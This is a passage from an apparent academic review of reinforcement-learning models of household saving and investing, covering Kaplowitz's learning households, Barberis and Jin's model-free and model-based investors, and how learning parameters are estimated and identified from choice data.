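The network estimates $\widehat{EV}(y,a')$, the value of carrying savings $a'$ into the next quarter given current income $y$. Once the household learns its new income $y'$, it computes the surprise

$$\epsilon = \beta\Big[\max_{a''}Q(a',y',a'')-\widehat{EV}(y,a')\Big]$$

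where $a''$ is what it will save next. Kaplowitz's explanation of the two patterns then runs as follows.

1. The household loses its job and finds itself worse off than it expected. The surprise is negative, so the network lowers its estimate at the household's current savings.
2. The network also lowers its estimates at other levels of savings, but by less the further away they are. Suppose the estimate falls by 0.10 at savings of 0.5, by 0.06 at 1.0 and by 0.04 at 1.5.
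3. Raising savings from 0.5 to 1.0 now looks worth 0.04 more than before. The household saves more and spends less.
4. Raising savings from 1.0 to 1.5 looks worth only 0.02 more. The added appeal of saving fades as savings grow, so when a payment arrives the household spends a larger share of it.

The algebra separates the two effects. With logarithmic satisfaction, the household spends the amount $c$ at which $1/c$ equals $\beta$ times the slope of $\widehat{EV}$. If $\kappa$ is the rate at which that slope falls as savings rise, then

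$$\text{MPC} = \frac{\beta\kappa c^2}{1+\beta\kappa c^2}$$

A steeper value function lowers consumption $c$, and this lowers the MPC unless the value function also becomes sufficiently more curved. Kaplowitz illustrates this with $\widehat{EV}=g_0+g_1a'+g_2a'^2$ and $\beta=0.96$. With $g_1=1$ and $g_2=-0.02$, a household with cash of 2 spends 1.08 and has an MPC of 4.3 per cent. Raising $g_1$ to 1.3 cuts spending to 0.83 and the MPC to 2.6 per cent. If $g_2$ also changes to −0.05, spending is 0.88 and the MPC is 6.9 per cent, so the household spends less than it did originally but would spend more of any extra cash.

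This explanation applies only to savings above the household's current level. The surprise lowers the value function most near the current level, so below that level, saving more looks less worthwhile than before. For example, if the estimate at zero savings also falls by 0.06, raising savings from 0 to 0.5 looks worth 0.04 less. The explanation therefore suits households whose savings are already close to zero. In one of Kaplowitz's experiments, a household that had been unemployed for four quarters in a row spent less than the rational household at low savings but more at high savings.

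### Does pessimism flatten spending?

Malmendier and Shen attribute their finding to beliefs. They argue that unemployment makes people expect more unemployment and plan accordingly, as anticipated-utility agents do. To test this rival explanation, Kaplowitz multiplied the chances of losing a job and of staying unemployed by 1.5, then rescaled the probabilities to sum to one. This raised the chance of job loss from 6.1 to 8.8 per cent and of staying unemployed from 61 to 70 per cent. The exact plan for these beliefs had lower spending and a lower MPC. Kaplowitz attributes the lower MPC to prudence, the motive to save more when the future is riskier, and concludes that pessimism can explain the scar but not the high MPCs.

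Prudence alone doesn't have that effect. The household that has 100 this year and will have either 100 or 40 next year spends 98.6 if it puts the risk of job loss at 2 per cent, and would spend 51 per cent of a small windfall. If it puts the risk at 10 per cent, it spends 93.9 and would spend 53 per cent of the windfall. Pessimism lowers its spending but slightly raises its MPC, because with more cash it worries less about losing its job and cuts back less.

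The borrowing limit can reverse this. With 95 this year instead of 100, the optimistic household would like to borrow but can't, so it spends everything it has and would spend a small windfall too. The pessimistic household saves a little and would spend only about 53 per cent of the windfall. So pessimism lowers the MPC when it stops the limit from constraining a household, but Kaplowitz's puzzle is about households that the limit already doesn't constrain. Kaplowitz tried one degree of pessimism and acknowledges that no theorem known to him or her guarantees the result. The comparison meant to separate learned values from updated beliefs is therefore weaker than it looks.

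### What a rational household would do with the money

Kaplowitz compares the simulated MPCs of 0.50 and 0.34 with figures of 0.03 and 0.16 from other economists' rational models. Those figures are for small windfalls to households away from the borrowing limit, while Kaplowitz's households are unemployed, impatient and receiving a large sum. A fairer benchmark is a rational household in the same position. Solving its Bellman equation with Kaplowitz's calibration gives approximately these results:

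| Savings, in quarters of earnings | Rational MPC out of the payment |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.16 |

A household with no savings can't raise its spending until the payment arrives, so even a rational one then spends nearly half of it (0.47). If the households that started poor still had less in the bank two years later, a simulation without learning would also produce a gap between the groups. Kaplowitz doesn't report such a simulation. Learning is most needed to explain the 0.34 for the households that started rich, provided that they still had decent savings.

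The scar from past unemployment needs the same check. Kaplowitz's regression controls for savings with a straight line, but a rational household's spending rises more and more slowly as savings grow. In the solution above, an employed household spends 1.07 with savings of 1 and 1.17 with savings of 2. A straight line through those points predicts spending of 0.97 at zero savings, but the household actually spends 0.92. People who have often been unemployed tend to have little saved, so the regression could attribute this shortfall to past unemployment even if households learned nothing from it. Malmendier and Shen's own controls include logarithms of wealth, which reduces the problem in their data. Running Kaplowitz's regression on simulated rational households would show how much of the −0.038 appears without any learning.

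### Robustness and free choices

Kaplowitz does report how the MPC gap changes when households have more experience before they are sorted into low and high savers.

| Quarters of experience before sorting | Low savers | High savers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| 15 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| 30 | 0.52 | 0.52 | −0.01 |
| 40 | 0.56 | 0.59 | −0.03 |

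The gap is no longer statistically significant from 15 quarters on. This is awkward, because most people in Ganong and colleagues' data had been earning and spending for much longer than that by 2018. The match with the data comes from households in their first few years after leaving the rational solution.

The samples also look small. Kaplowitz lists 50 households in the simulation, and at these job-loss and job-finding rates only about seven are unemployed at any time. The scar regression uses 4,692 observations, which is more than a simulation of 50 households over 50 quarters can produce, so at least that result must come from a larger simulation.

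Several technical choices could affect the results:

- **The starting network.** Kaplowitz stopped the initial training once the largest error in the values fell below 0.0025, and chose among fits partly by eye. Near the best choice, spending a bit too much costs very little, so if that error is in units of the value function, it could in the worst case move spending by about 0.08 and the measured MPC by 0.2. The plotted starting policy is close to the rational one, so the actual error was probably much smaller.
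- **Smoothing.** The fitted polynomial smooths the plotted spending rules, but the MPCs in the results come from the raw network, whose spending rule wobbles.
- **The optimiser.** Kaplowitz uses Adam, which scales each step by the size of recent ones. A large surprise and a small surprise can therefore change the network by similar amounts, which weakens the reading of the error as felt disappointment.

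None of the reported checks varies the network size, the learning rate or the optimiser. Rawat warns that small choices of this kind can decide whether a reinforcement-learning algorithm works at all, so I would want another researcher to vary these first.

### Impatient people or unlucky people

Ganong and colleagues interpret their result differently, suggesting that spending depends on people's permanent behavioural characteristics as well as the money they currently have. On this view, some people had little in the bank in 2018 because they spend whatever they get, and they spent what they got in 2020 too.

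Kaplowitz objects that impatient people would spend more on average, while Malmendier and Shen's scarred households spend less. But the findings of higher marginal propensities to consume (MPCs) and lower spending come from different people, over different periods, sorted in different ways. Impatience could explain the higher MPCs and pessimism the lower spending. A single mechanism would be simpler, but nobody has shown that the same households have both.

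Ganong and Noel (2019), in *Consumer Spending During Unemployment*, find that spending drops sharply when unemployment benefits run out, even though the date is predictable. They show that this drop is inconsistent with a model of rational households that face borrowing limits. Kaplowitz's learner might well cut its spending in the same way, because its state includes savings and employment but not the weeks of benefit remaining, so it couldn't anticipate the date. A short-sighted household would also fail to prepare, so the finding is evidence against the rational model but doesn't favour learned values over impatience.

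Better evidence would come from people who lost their jobs through no fault of their own, for instance because a factory closed. Researchers could compare them with similar workers who kept their jobs and now have the same savings, and measure how much each group spends and how it responds to a payment. They could also ask people in both groups how likely they think they are to lose a job. If the two groups gave the same answer but behaved differently, the difference would be hard to explain by a change in how likely people think job loss is.

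The same difficulty affects attempts to explain who becomes rich. Kuriksha (2021), in *An Economy of Neural Networks*, simulated an economy in which each household is a neural network that learns from its own past how much to save. Learning was unstable, and some households fell into traps where they saved far too much or nothing at all. Kuriksha suggests this could explain several puzzles in the distribution of wealth. But a population of patient and impatient people would also contain heavy savers and non-savers. And as with Shi's extreme savers, it is unclear whether a trapped household represents a mistaken person or a network that failed to train.

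### How long people remember returns and inflation

Malmendier and Stefan Nagel produced the best-known evidence that experience affects investors. In *Depression Babies* (2011), they found that people who had lived through higher stock returns were more likely to own shares and put more of their money into them. For someone with $n$ years of experience, they gave the return $j$ years back a weight proportional to

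$$(n+1-j)^{\lambda}$$

and estimated $\lambda$ at about 1.3. With 30 years of experience, the latest year then gets 7 per cent of the weight and the last ten years together get 60 per cent, which leaves 40 per cent for the two decades before that.

*Learning from Inflation Experiences* (2016) studies people's forecasts of inflation. Its estimates imply a learning rate of about 3 divided by age in quarters, or 3 per cent at age 25 and 1.3 per cent at 60. Younger people therefore change their forecasts more after a surprise. This rate gives recent experience more weight than a plain average would, but it still satisfies the conditions for convergence.

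The inflation study matters for choosing between theories because it examines stated forecasts. Experience affects what people expect, so a researcher who finds that experience also affects behaviour can't assume that it does so without changing people's beliefs.

### Barberis and Jin's two systems

Barberis and Jin (2026), in *Model-free and Model-based Learning as Joint Drivers of Investor Behavior*, argue that for investors some of it does. Each year, their investor puts between 0 and 100 per cent of their wealth into the stock market, in steps of 10, and keeps the rest in an asset that pays no interest. The reward is the logarithm of the portfolio's gross return $R_p$. The model-free system values each allocation $a$ by Q-learning:

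$$Q^{MF}(a)\leftarrow Q^{MF}(a)+\eta\,\big[\log R_p+\beta\max_b Q^{MF}(b)-Q^{MF}(a)\big]$$

It also makes smaller changes to the values of similar allocations. The model-based system instead keeps a list of past market returns with a probability for each. After a new return, it gives that return the probability $\eta$ and multiplies all the others by $1-\eta$. With a learning rate of 0.33, the last three years get probabilities of 33, 22 and 15 per cent. It then works out what each allocation would be worth if future returns followed this list. The investor combines the two values,

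$$Q(a)=(1-w)\,Q^{MF}(a)+w\,Q^{MB}(a)$$

and chooses by softmax.

The model-based and model-free systems can favour different shareholdings. Suppose the market rises by 30 per cent. The model-based system's estimate of future returns goes up, which favours holding more shares, whatever the investor held before. In the model-free system, the gain reinforces the investor's existing allocation. An investor who had 20 per cent in shares earned 6 per cent, which reinforces staying at 20 per cent. One who had 80 per cent earned 24 per cent, which is a much stronger reinforcement for staying at 80. Averaged over investors, good returns therefore raise model-free shareholdings as well, even if no one expects further gains.

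Barberis and Jin use two properties of the model-free system to explain several facts. It usually revises mainly its value estimate for the allocation the investor has just tried, so old returns keep their influence for a long time. It also starts learning only when the investor enters the market, while the model-based system can study earlier returns on a chart.

**Experienced returns.** In the simulations, returns after an investor enters the market affect the investor's allocation distinctly more than returns just before entry. Across 600 combinations of settings, this pattern nearly always appeared with $w=0.5$ and never appeared with only the model-based system.

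Investors' stock return forecasts depend more on recent returns than their portfolios do. Barberis and Jin fitted Malmendier and Nagel's formula to survey forecasts and found a $\lambda$ of about 37, which puts roughly 72 per cent of the weight on the latest year, compared with 7 per cent for portfolios. In the model, an investor has to use the model-based system to answer a survey but uses both systems to choose a portfolio.

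**Weak links between forecasts and portfolios.** Stefano Giglio and colleagues found that investors who expect returns to be one percentage point higher hold only about one percentage point more of their portfolio in shares. With logarithmic utility and annual volatility of 20 per cent, the textbook model predicts an increase of about 25 percentage points. The simulations come close to the observed figure when $w$ is 0.5.

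About 40 per cent of purely model-free investors show inertia, keeping the same allocation from one year to the next, compared with slightly more than 10 per cent of purely model-based investors.

Barberis and Jin then fitted the model to three of the facts it is meant to explain: survey forecasts, the link from forecasts to portfolios, and the weights on experienced returns. The best fit had average learning rates of 0.33 for the model-based system and 0.26 for the model-free one, and a $w$ of 0.38, so the model-free system has most of the influence. Matching those three facts is not an independent test, because they were used to fit the model. To check that the model wasn't flexible enough to fit anything, Barberis and Jin also fitted it to 100,000 artificial patterns. Its squared error averaged 2.897 on these, compared with 0.115 on the real ones. This is reassuring, although comparing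 the model with a serious rival theory would be a harder test.

### Inattention, beliefs and risk-taking

Inattention is one rival explanation. Barberis and Jin simulated investors who had only the model-based system and adjusted their portfolios with a probability of 10 per cent a year. These investors also showed inertia, long memories in their portfolios and a weak link between portfolios and forecasts, at 0.70 points per point. In a version where investors adjusted only when the gain exceeded a cost, the link was 1.06, almost exactly what Giglio and colleagues found. However, the inattentive investors did not reproduce the effect of experience. They usually gave more weight to the last return before they entered the market than to the first one after it, because they were paying attention when they entered but often were not a year later.

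The case for the model-free system therefore depends heavily on that break at the date of entry, for which the evidence is indirect. Malmendier and Nagel counted returns from birth. A child who lives through a crash has no portfolio and gets no reward or punishment from it, so Barberis and Jin's model-free system would learn nothing. If childhood returns do affect adult portfolios, the effect must come through another channel, such as beliefs or parents. Data on when people first bought shares would allow a sharper test.

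The model fits the data less well with Bayesian learning. When Barberis and Jin made both learning rates decline over time, as suits an unchanging world, the simulated investors' forecasts weighted all past returns equally, unlike those of survey respondents. The model still worked fairly well when only the model-free rate declined. So to fit the data, the model seems to need forecasts that overweight recent years, but not a constant model-free learning rate.

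Model-free learning might also explain why many households own no shares. Suppose an investor has only the model-free system, can hold either all shares or none, and initially values both options at zero. The investor buys shares and the market falls by 20 per cent. With a learning rate of 0.5 and softmax randomness $\delta$ of 1/30, Barberis and Jin's usual illustrative values, the investor then has a 3.4 per cent chance of buying shares in any year and would stay out for about 29 years on average, a case of the hot stove effect. With the estimated learning rate of 0.26 and $\delta$ of 0.05, the chance is 24 per cent and the average absence is about four years. Long absences therefore depend on parameter values that the other facts don't support, and non-participation isn't among the five applications in Barberis and Jin's latest version. A fixed cost of investing would also keep out households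 with little to invest.

### Tests that could tell them apart

Barberis and Jin propose testing the model directly by adding up, for each allocation an investor has tried, the log returns earned in the years after the investor chose it. The investor should next choose the allocation with the highest total. A theory based only on experienced returns predicts that everyone who lived through a boom will want more shares. Under model-free learning, an investor who had 20 per cent in shares during the boom may be content to stay there. In simulated data, the measure predicts choices well when the model-free system is in control and hardly at all when it is not. Nobody has yet run the test on real portfolios, because it requires the holdings and returns of many individuals over many years.

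Existing work is a long way from testing the model on real households and investors. Vasilaki (2016) and a co-author fitted Q-learning to a small sample of 46 players of an online financial market game. A simple version that covered only selling captured at least some of the players' decisions. In *Once Burned, Twice Shy*, Zhu, Vyetrenko and colleagues (2023) trained artificial traders in a simulated stock market. Traders that had never been through a bubble chased rising prices and made bubbles bigger, while those that had been through one traded on underlying value and sometimes prevented the next. Researchers could test this prediction on real investors, but investors who had simply updated their beliefs about crashes might behave the same way.

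Any test on real portfolios also has to rule out changes in the willingness to take risks. Investors whose shares do well become richer, which may make them more comfortable with risk and lead them to buy more shares even if they have learned nothing. *Wealth Fluctuations and Risk Preferences* (2023) shows how to look for this wealth effect in the portfolios of millions of American investors. If risk aversion doesn't depend on wealth, the effects of income growth and portfolio returns on the share of wealth in risky assets should roughly cancel out, so a positive total is evidence that people take more risk as they get richer. Changes in income can help separate the wealth effect from reinforcement, because a pay rise makes someone richer but doesn't reward any particular allocation, so a model-free investor has no reason to respond to it.

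## Estimating the model from choices

Barberis and Jin set their investors' learning rates by making simulated averages resemble a few facts about real investors. A researcher who observes one person's repeated choices and the reward from each can estimate the parameters better, because this sequence contains information about how fast the person learns, how often they choose something other than the option they value most, and what they expected at the start. Psychologists have estimated such parameters in the laboratory for decades, and some of their recent results cast doubt on whether people learn values at all.

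### The likelihood of a sequence of choices

Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, set out the usual procedure. The researcher guesses the parameters and runs the person's history through the learning rule. Before each round, the rule gives the probability that a learner with those parameters would make the choice the person actually made. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood, and its logarithm is a sum:

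$$\log L(\eta,\delta,Q_0)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(a_t\mid \text{choices and rewards before } t;\ \eta,\delta,Q_0)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\delta$ the randomness of softmax choice and $Q_0$ the starting values. The maximum likelihood estimates are the parameter values that maximize this sum.

Suppose a person can press button A or button B, each of which pays 1 or 0. They press A, B, B and A, and the first three presses pay 0, 1 and 0. The researcher tries $\eta=0.4$, $\delta=0.2$ and starting values of 0.5.

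| Round | Value of A | Value of B | Choice | Probability of that choice | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | A | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.50 | B | 0.73 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.70 | B | 0.88 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.42 | A | 0.35 | not needed |

In round 2, for example, B's value is 0.2 higher, so the model chooses it with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.2/0.2})=0.73$. The four probabilities multiply to 0.114. A learning rate of 0.8 fits better, giving 0.174. If $\delta$ can vary too, the best fit is a learning rate of 1 with no randomness, which gives 0.25.

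Four choices are far too few to support that estimate. If the researcher estimates the starting values as well, the fit becomes perfect. A learner that starts with A at 0.9 and B at 0.6, has a learning rate of 0.5 and never chooses at random would make exactly these choices. The Bayesian information criterion guards against such overfitting by adding a penalty for each parameter. It equals $-2\log L + k\log T$, where $L$ is the likelihood, $k$ is the number of parameters and $T$ is the number of choices, and a lower score is better. The perfect learner with four parameters, the learner with two and a coin toss with none all score 5.5.

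Real experiments run for many more rounds, but the researcher still needs to check that the method works. Wilson and Collins recommend testing it first on simulated learners whose parameters are known. They simulated 1,000 learners, each choosing 1,000 times between a machine that paid out 20 per cent of the time and one that paid out 80 per cent of the time. The estimates were fairly close to the true parameters, and the estimates of $\delta$ were most accurate when $\delta$ lay between 0.1 and 1. In another simulation, leaving a simple preference for the left-hand button out of the model distorted the estimates of both the learning rate and the randomness.

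Comparisons between rival models need the same check on simulated choices. Wilson and Collins generated choices from five rules and fitted all five to each set. When the choices were noisy and came from the most complicated rule, which combined value learning with a tendency to repeat past choices, the model-selection criterion identified that rule only 30 per cent of the time. A more direct safeguard is to fit each model to some of the data and compare how well the models predict the rest.

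A model can predict choices well but fail to reproduce the behaviour behind them. Wilson and Collins describe an example by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues in which the better option sometimes became the worse one. A model that merely repeated past choices predicted the next choice better than one that responded to the last reward, because the learner tended to repeat its choices. But when simulated without the learner's choices as input, the first model did not respond to rewards and never switched when the options did. A saving model fitted to households could fail in the same way, since last year's saving predicts this year's quite well under almost any theory. Researchers should therefore also simulate the fitted model without the real choices.

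Household data fall well short of these standards. A researcher might observe a few dozen saving decisions per household, and nobody records the satisfaction each one brought. Network learners such as Shi's are also harder to estimate because their choices depend on a random starting network and random draws from memory. An exact likelihood would have to average over all possible starting networks and draws. Matching simulated averages to observed ones avoids that calculation but uses much less of the information in the data.

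### Fitted learners in repeated games

Economists first tested reinforcement learning on people playing games for money. In *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, Roth and Erev (1995) used one of the simplest rules. Each option has a propensity, and the player chooses it with a probability proportional to that propensity. After choosing an option, the player adds its payoff to its propensity. If two options start at 10 each and the player earns 5 from one, the probability of choosing it again rises from 50 to 60 per cent. If they start at 100 each, it rises only to 51 per cent. Learning therefore slows down with experience, because propensities grow as payoffs accumulate.

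Roth and Erev applied the rule to three games that people had played for ten rounds. In all three, standard theory predicts that one player will take nearly everything. In the market game, nine buyers bid for one object, and by round ten the share of bids at the highest feasible prices ranged from almost 40 to over 70 per cent across countries. In a game about paying for a public good, the predicted outcome was also the most common by round ten. But in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split of 1,000 tokens and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing, proposers never came close to demanding everything. The most common demand in round one was 500 in all four countries. By round ten it was still 500 in the United States and Slovenia, and had risen to 600 in Israel.

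The same learning rule reproduced all of this. A responder who turns down 5 tokens loses only those 5 and so learns only very slowly to accept, while a proposer whose greedy demand fails loses far more and soon stops making it. Simulations that started from behaviour in each country also drifted apart much as the real players did. That is impressive for such a simple rule, but it doesn't show that learning is the reason, because responders who dislike unfair offers would turn them down too.

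Erev and Roth (1998), in *Predicting How People Play Games*, gathered every experiment they could find with at least 100 rounds of a game whose only equilibrium requires players to randomise. As a harder test, they predicted each experiment using parameters estimated from the others. A reinforcement model with a single parameter predicted better than equilibrium did.

Reinforcement learners ignore what the other options would have paid. Camerer and Ho (1999), in *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*, let the data decide how much this information counts. After each round, the attraction $A_k$ of option $k$ becomes

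$$A_k \leftarrow \frac{\phi N A_k + w_k x_k}{\rho N + 1}$$

where $x_k$ is what the option paid or would have paid, and $N$ measures past experience and itself becomes $\rho N+1$. The parameters $\phi$ and $\rho$ control how quickly the past fades. The weight $w_k$ is 1 for the chosen option and $\xi$ for the others. With $\xi$ and $\rho$ at zero, this is reinforcement learning. With $\xi$ at 1 and $\rho$ equal to $\phi$, the player behaves like someone who forecasts opponents from their past moves and responds to the forecast.

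Across three sets of experiments, $\xi$ was generally around 0.5. The combined model usually beat both special cases, although belief models did better in some games where one player's gain is the other's loss. In the working-paper version, Camerer and Ho (1997) add that reinforcement models often fitted better than belief models but predicted new data worse. Investors who stay out of shares after an early loss can still see in the news what shares would have earned them. If they give those returns half the weight of their own, as this estimate of $\xi$ implies, they shouldn't stay out for as long as a pure reinforcement learner would.

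Belief models were at a disadvantage in these comparisons because researchers had to guess people's beliefs. Nyarko and Schotter (2000), in *Comparing Learning Models with Ideal Micro-Experimental Data Sets*, asked players to state them. In one experiment, 28 people played a game with two options 60 times against the same opponent. Before each round they wrote down how likely the opponent was to choose each option, and they earned money for accurate forecasts. A model that used these stated beliefs had an average squared error of 0.126, compared with 0.198 for Camerer and Ho's model and 0.247 for reinforcement learning. Predicting 50 per cent every time would score 0.25. A belief model that calculated beliefs from the opponent's past moves scored 0.206, so most of the gain came from observing beliefs. The stated beliefs changed sharply from round to round, which a smooth average of past moves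 cannot reproduce, so how people formed them remains an open question.

### The two-step task

Unlike these experiments, the two-step task, which Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011, tests whether people plan through a chain of states. Each round begins with a choice between two pictures. Each picture leads to its own second pair of pictures 70 per cent of the time and to the other picture's pair 30 per cent. The person then chooses a picture from that pair and may win money. The chance of winning with each picture drifts slowly.

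Suppose a person's first choice leads to the less usual pair, and the person wins. A model-free learner repeats the first choice because it ended in a reward, while a model-based learner switches to the other picture because it leads to that pair more often. Over 201 rounds, the 17 participants showed both tendencies, with a median weight of 0.39 on model-based values. Barberis and Jin's estimate for investors is similar, at 0.38.

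That agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare (2020) gave people fuller instructions for a two-step task, and their choices became almost entirely model-based. They also showed that an agent that only plans, but misunderstands the task, can look like a mixture of the two systems. Part of what researchers had measured as model-free learning may therefore have been planning based on false beliefs about the task.

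### Memory and habit instead of values

Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, challenges value learning more directly by reanalysing seven datasets with 594 participants in all. In the main task, people learned by trial and error which of three buttons was correct for each of two to six pictures. The key evidence is which wrong button they pressed when they made a mistake. A value learner lowers its estimate of a button that has failed, so it should be more likely to try the other wrong button next time.

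With only two or three pictures to learn, people avoided their earlier mistakes. With six pictures, they were about as likely to repeat an old mistake as to make the other possible mistake, in four of the five datasets that included six. No mixture of working memory and value learning that Collins tried could reproduce this. The best model combined working memory with a habit process. The working memory learns at once but holds little and forgets quickly, while the habit process makes the person more likely to repeat any choice they have just made, right or wrong.

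On its own, this habit performs no better than chance. But when memory leads the person to choose good options, the habit repeats those choices, and the resulting behaviour can look just like value learning. In a simulated choice between two machines, the habit came to favour the better one much as a value learner would. Most simple experiments therefore can't distinguish habit from value learning.

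Collins acknowledges that untested versions of reinforcement learning might still explain the errors, and that a model with memory, habit and values can reproduce their pattern, although it fits worse overall. *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* (2026) offers evidence for value learning. It reports that people learn values for features of a choice that they know to be irrelevant, which neither good memory nor good reasoning would lead them to do. Habit is also hard to measure. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (2024) compared six tasks meant to measure it and found that people's scores on different tasks were almost unrelated.

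A larger study, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues' *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (2026), reached a similar conclusion about value learning by a different method. In it, 862 people chose repeatedly among four options whose payoffs drifted. The best conventional reinforcement-learning model predicted 60.6 per cent of choices by people whose data weren't used to fit it. Replacing its learning rule with a neural network that could represent a rule of any form raised this only to 60.8 per cent, so the form of the rule wasn't what limited the predictions. A model with a separate, richer memory of past rewards reached 68.3 per cent. One clue to the difference is that people liked options whose rewards had just risen, whereas a learner that keeps a running average prefers, of two options with the same latest reward, the one whose previous reward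 was higher. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (2026) reanalysed these choices and found that the value of a chosen option could simply be its latest reward, with no gradual revision.

Rounds in these tasks are seconds apart, so people can hold earlier outcomes in working memory, which they can't do between two job losses ten years apart. The findings therefore weaken the laboratory case for value learning, but they don't show that memory and habit explain saving. They do suggest a test for investors who keep the same allocation year after year. If reinforcement is the cause, investors should be more likely to keep their allocation after a good year than after a bad one, whereas if the cause is Collins's kind of habit, the year's return should make no difference.

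### Learning rates that change with the task

Learning rates measured in the laboratory may not be suitable for a model of saving, because they can differ widely even between laboratory tasks. In *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022) compared the learning rates of 291 people aged 8 to 30 who completed three tasks in one session. The average learning rate after good outcomes was 0.22 in the first task, 0.77 in the second and 0.07 in the third, and the rates varied more between tasks than between people.

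People's relative positions carried over a little better. Someone who learned quickly in the first task tended to learn quickly in each of the others, but learning speed in the second task did not predict learning speed in the third. Learning after bad outcomes varied with age in roughly opposite ways in two of the tasks. To check whether the method was at fault, Eckstein and colleagues simulated people who had the same parameters in every task. The method detected the consistency in these simulated people, and for most parameters the real participants were much less consistent.

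The differences make some sense. In the second task, the better option kept changing, so people had good reason to react strongly to news. In the third, a separate working memory did much of the learning. But borrowing a learning rate is still very risky, because the three laboratory rates would produce quite different theories of what losing a job does to a household. After three spells of unemployment, a household with a rate of 0.07 still gives its starting value 80 per cent of the weight. At 0.22 the share is 47 per cent, and at 0.77 it is about 1 per cent.

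A rule for how the learning rate responds to circumstances is more likely to transfer. In *The Economics of Learning Models*, Ho, Camerer and Chong replaced the fixed parameters of the combined model with functions of the player's experience, leaving one parameter to estimate. On seven games, this version predicted behaviour in new games as well as the original did. Ilut and Valchev's agent, whose learning rate depends on its own uncertainty, has the same advantage in principle, but nobody has yet estimated that model.

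### Wrong beliefs or unusual preferences

Ralph Hertwig and colleagues (2004) offered students a choice between 3 points for certain and a 10 per cent chance of 32. When the odds were described, 48 per cent chose the gamble. In a second group, who had to learn the odds by sampling each option as often as they liked, only 20 per cent did. These students typically drew about 15 times in all, and with seven draws from the gamble, nearly half would never have seen the 32. An observer who saw only their choices might mistake the effect of limited sampling for a dislike of risk. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar (2006) argued that most of the gap between the groups was due to what people had happened to see.

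In that experiment, the researchers could look up what each student had seen. Without such a record, researchers can't tell a mistaken belief from an unusual preference by looking at choices alone. The household in the earlier example earns 100 this year and will earn 100 next year if it keeps its job, or 40 if it loses the job. Two versions of this household give next year's satisfaction the following weights, relative to a weight of 1 for this year's.

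| | Household A | Household B |
|---|---|---|
| Believed chance of losing the job | 2% | 10% (correct) |
| Weight on satisfaction if employed | 1 | 1.09 |
| Weight on satisfaction if unemployed | 1 | 0.2 |
| Chance × weight, employed | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Chance × weight, unemployed | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Household A underestimates its risk of unemployment. Household B knows its risk, but spending matters much less to B when it is out of work, perhaps because it has time to cook and repair things. Saving depends only on the products in the last two rows, which are the same for both households, so both save 1.4. More data of the same kind would not distinguish them. If the government raised the income of the unemployed to 70, both would cut their saving to 0.4, and they would still make identical choices at any wage or interest rate.

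The difference matters for policy. If the government convinced both households that the risk was 10 per cent, A would raise its saving to 6.1 and be better off. B would change nothing, and a rule that forced it to save more would harm it.

Economists call this a problem of identification, which Rawat describes as the defining challenge of working with data that the researcher did not generate. It is easiest to see in dynamic discrete choice, the standard method for estimating forward-looking decisions such as when to replace an engine. If people choose by softmax and the researcher measures rewards in units of $\delta$, the odds of choosing $a$ over $b$ reveal the gap between their values:

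$$\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(b\mid s)}=r(s,a)-r(s,b)+\beta\sum_{s'}\big[\hat P(s'\mid s,a)-\hat P(s'\mid s,b)\big]V(s')$$

The left side is one number, but the right side contains both the rewards and the beliefs. The usual solution is to assume rational expectations, replace $\hat P$ with observed frequencies, and solve for the rewards. Any mistake in people's beliefs then biases the estimated rewards. Someone who overestimated the danger of Risky, for example, would appear to get less reward from it than they do.

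*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) gives a general framework for choosing such assumptions. A planner turns parameters, such as tastes and beliefs, into behaviour, and an inverse planner works back from behaviour to parameters. The parameters cannot be inferred from behaviour without some assumptions, so the researcher fixes some parameters in advance and estimates the rest. Standard methods for inferring rewards fix nearly everything except the rewards, by assuming that people know their world and optimise perfectly. The framework also lets the researcher fix the rewards and estimate, for example, how biased someone's beliefs are or how flexible their decisions look.

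The framework makes the assumptions explicit but can't show which are right. It finds the model in the chosen family that best fits the observed choices, whether or not that family contains the true model. An economist who assumes that household A has ordinary tastes will infer a belief of 2 per cent, while one who assumes a belief of 10 per cent will infer the tastes of household B and fit the data equally well.

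### Evidence that separates them

The simplest remedy is to ask people what they think the probability is. Household A would say 2 per cent and household B 10 per cent. Nyarko and Schotter found that stated beliefs can predict choices better than anything calculated from past play. But people may report carelessly, and a purely model-free learner has no probability to report.

Laboratory researchers can fix the rewards instead, because they choose the payments. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine (2018) gave people tasks with known goals and inferred from their mistakes how each person thought the controls worked. Assuming that this belief stays the same across tasks, they could then use it to work out what the person wanted in other tasks. In a test with 12 people playing a moon-landing game, a computer used the inferred beliefs to replace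 each command with one that had the effect the player seemed to intend, which improved their play.

A comparable study of households might pay people to guess how many of 100 colleagues will lose their jobs next year, then use those guesses to interpret their saving. Demand for insurance against losing one's own job would be a worse measure of belief, because the insurance pays out when the household is unemployed, so its appeal depends on the same product of belief and taste. The method also assumes that people use the same belief when guessing and saving. A model-free learner instead learns a separate value for each kind of choice, so what it has learned about saving wouldn't help it in the guessing game.

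Events that change beliefs but not tastes can help separate the two. A researcher could tell a random half of households the true risk of job loss and see who saves more. Experience can also reveal the difference, since household A should save more as it sees the risk for itself, while household B has nothing to learn. The inference from experience fails if losing a job also changes what people enjoy or how much risk they can bear.

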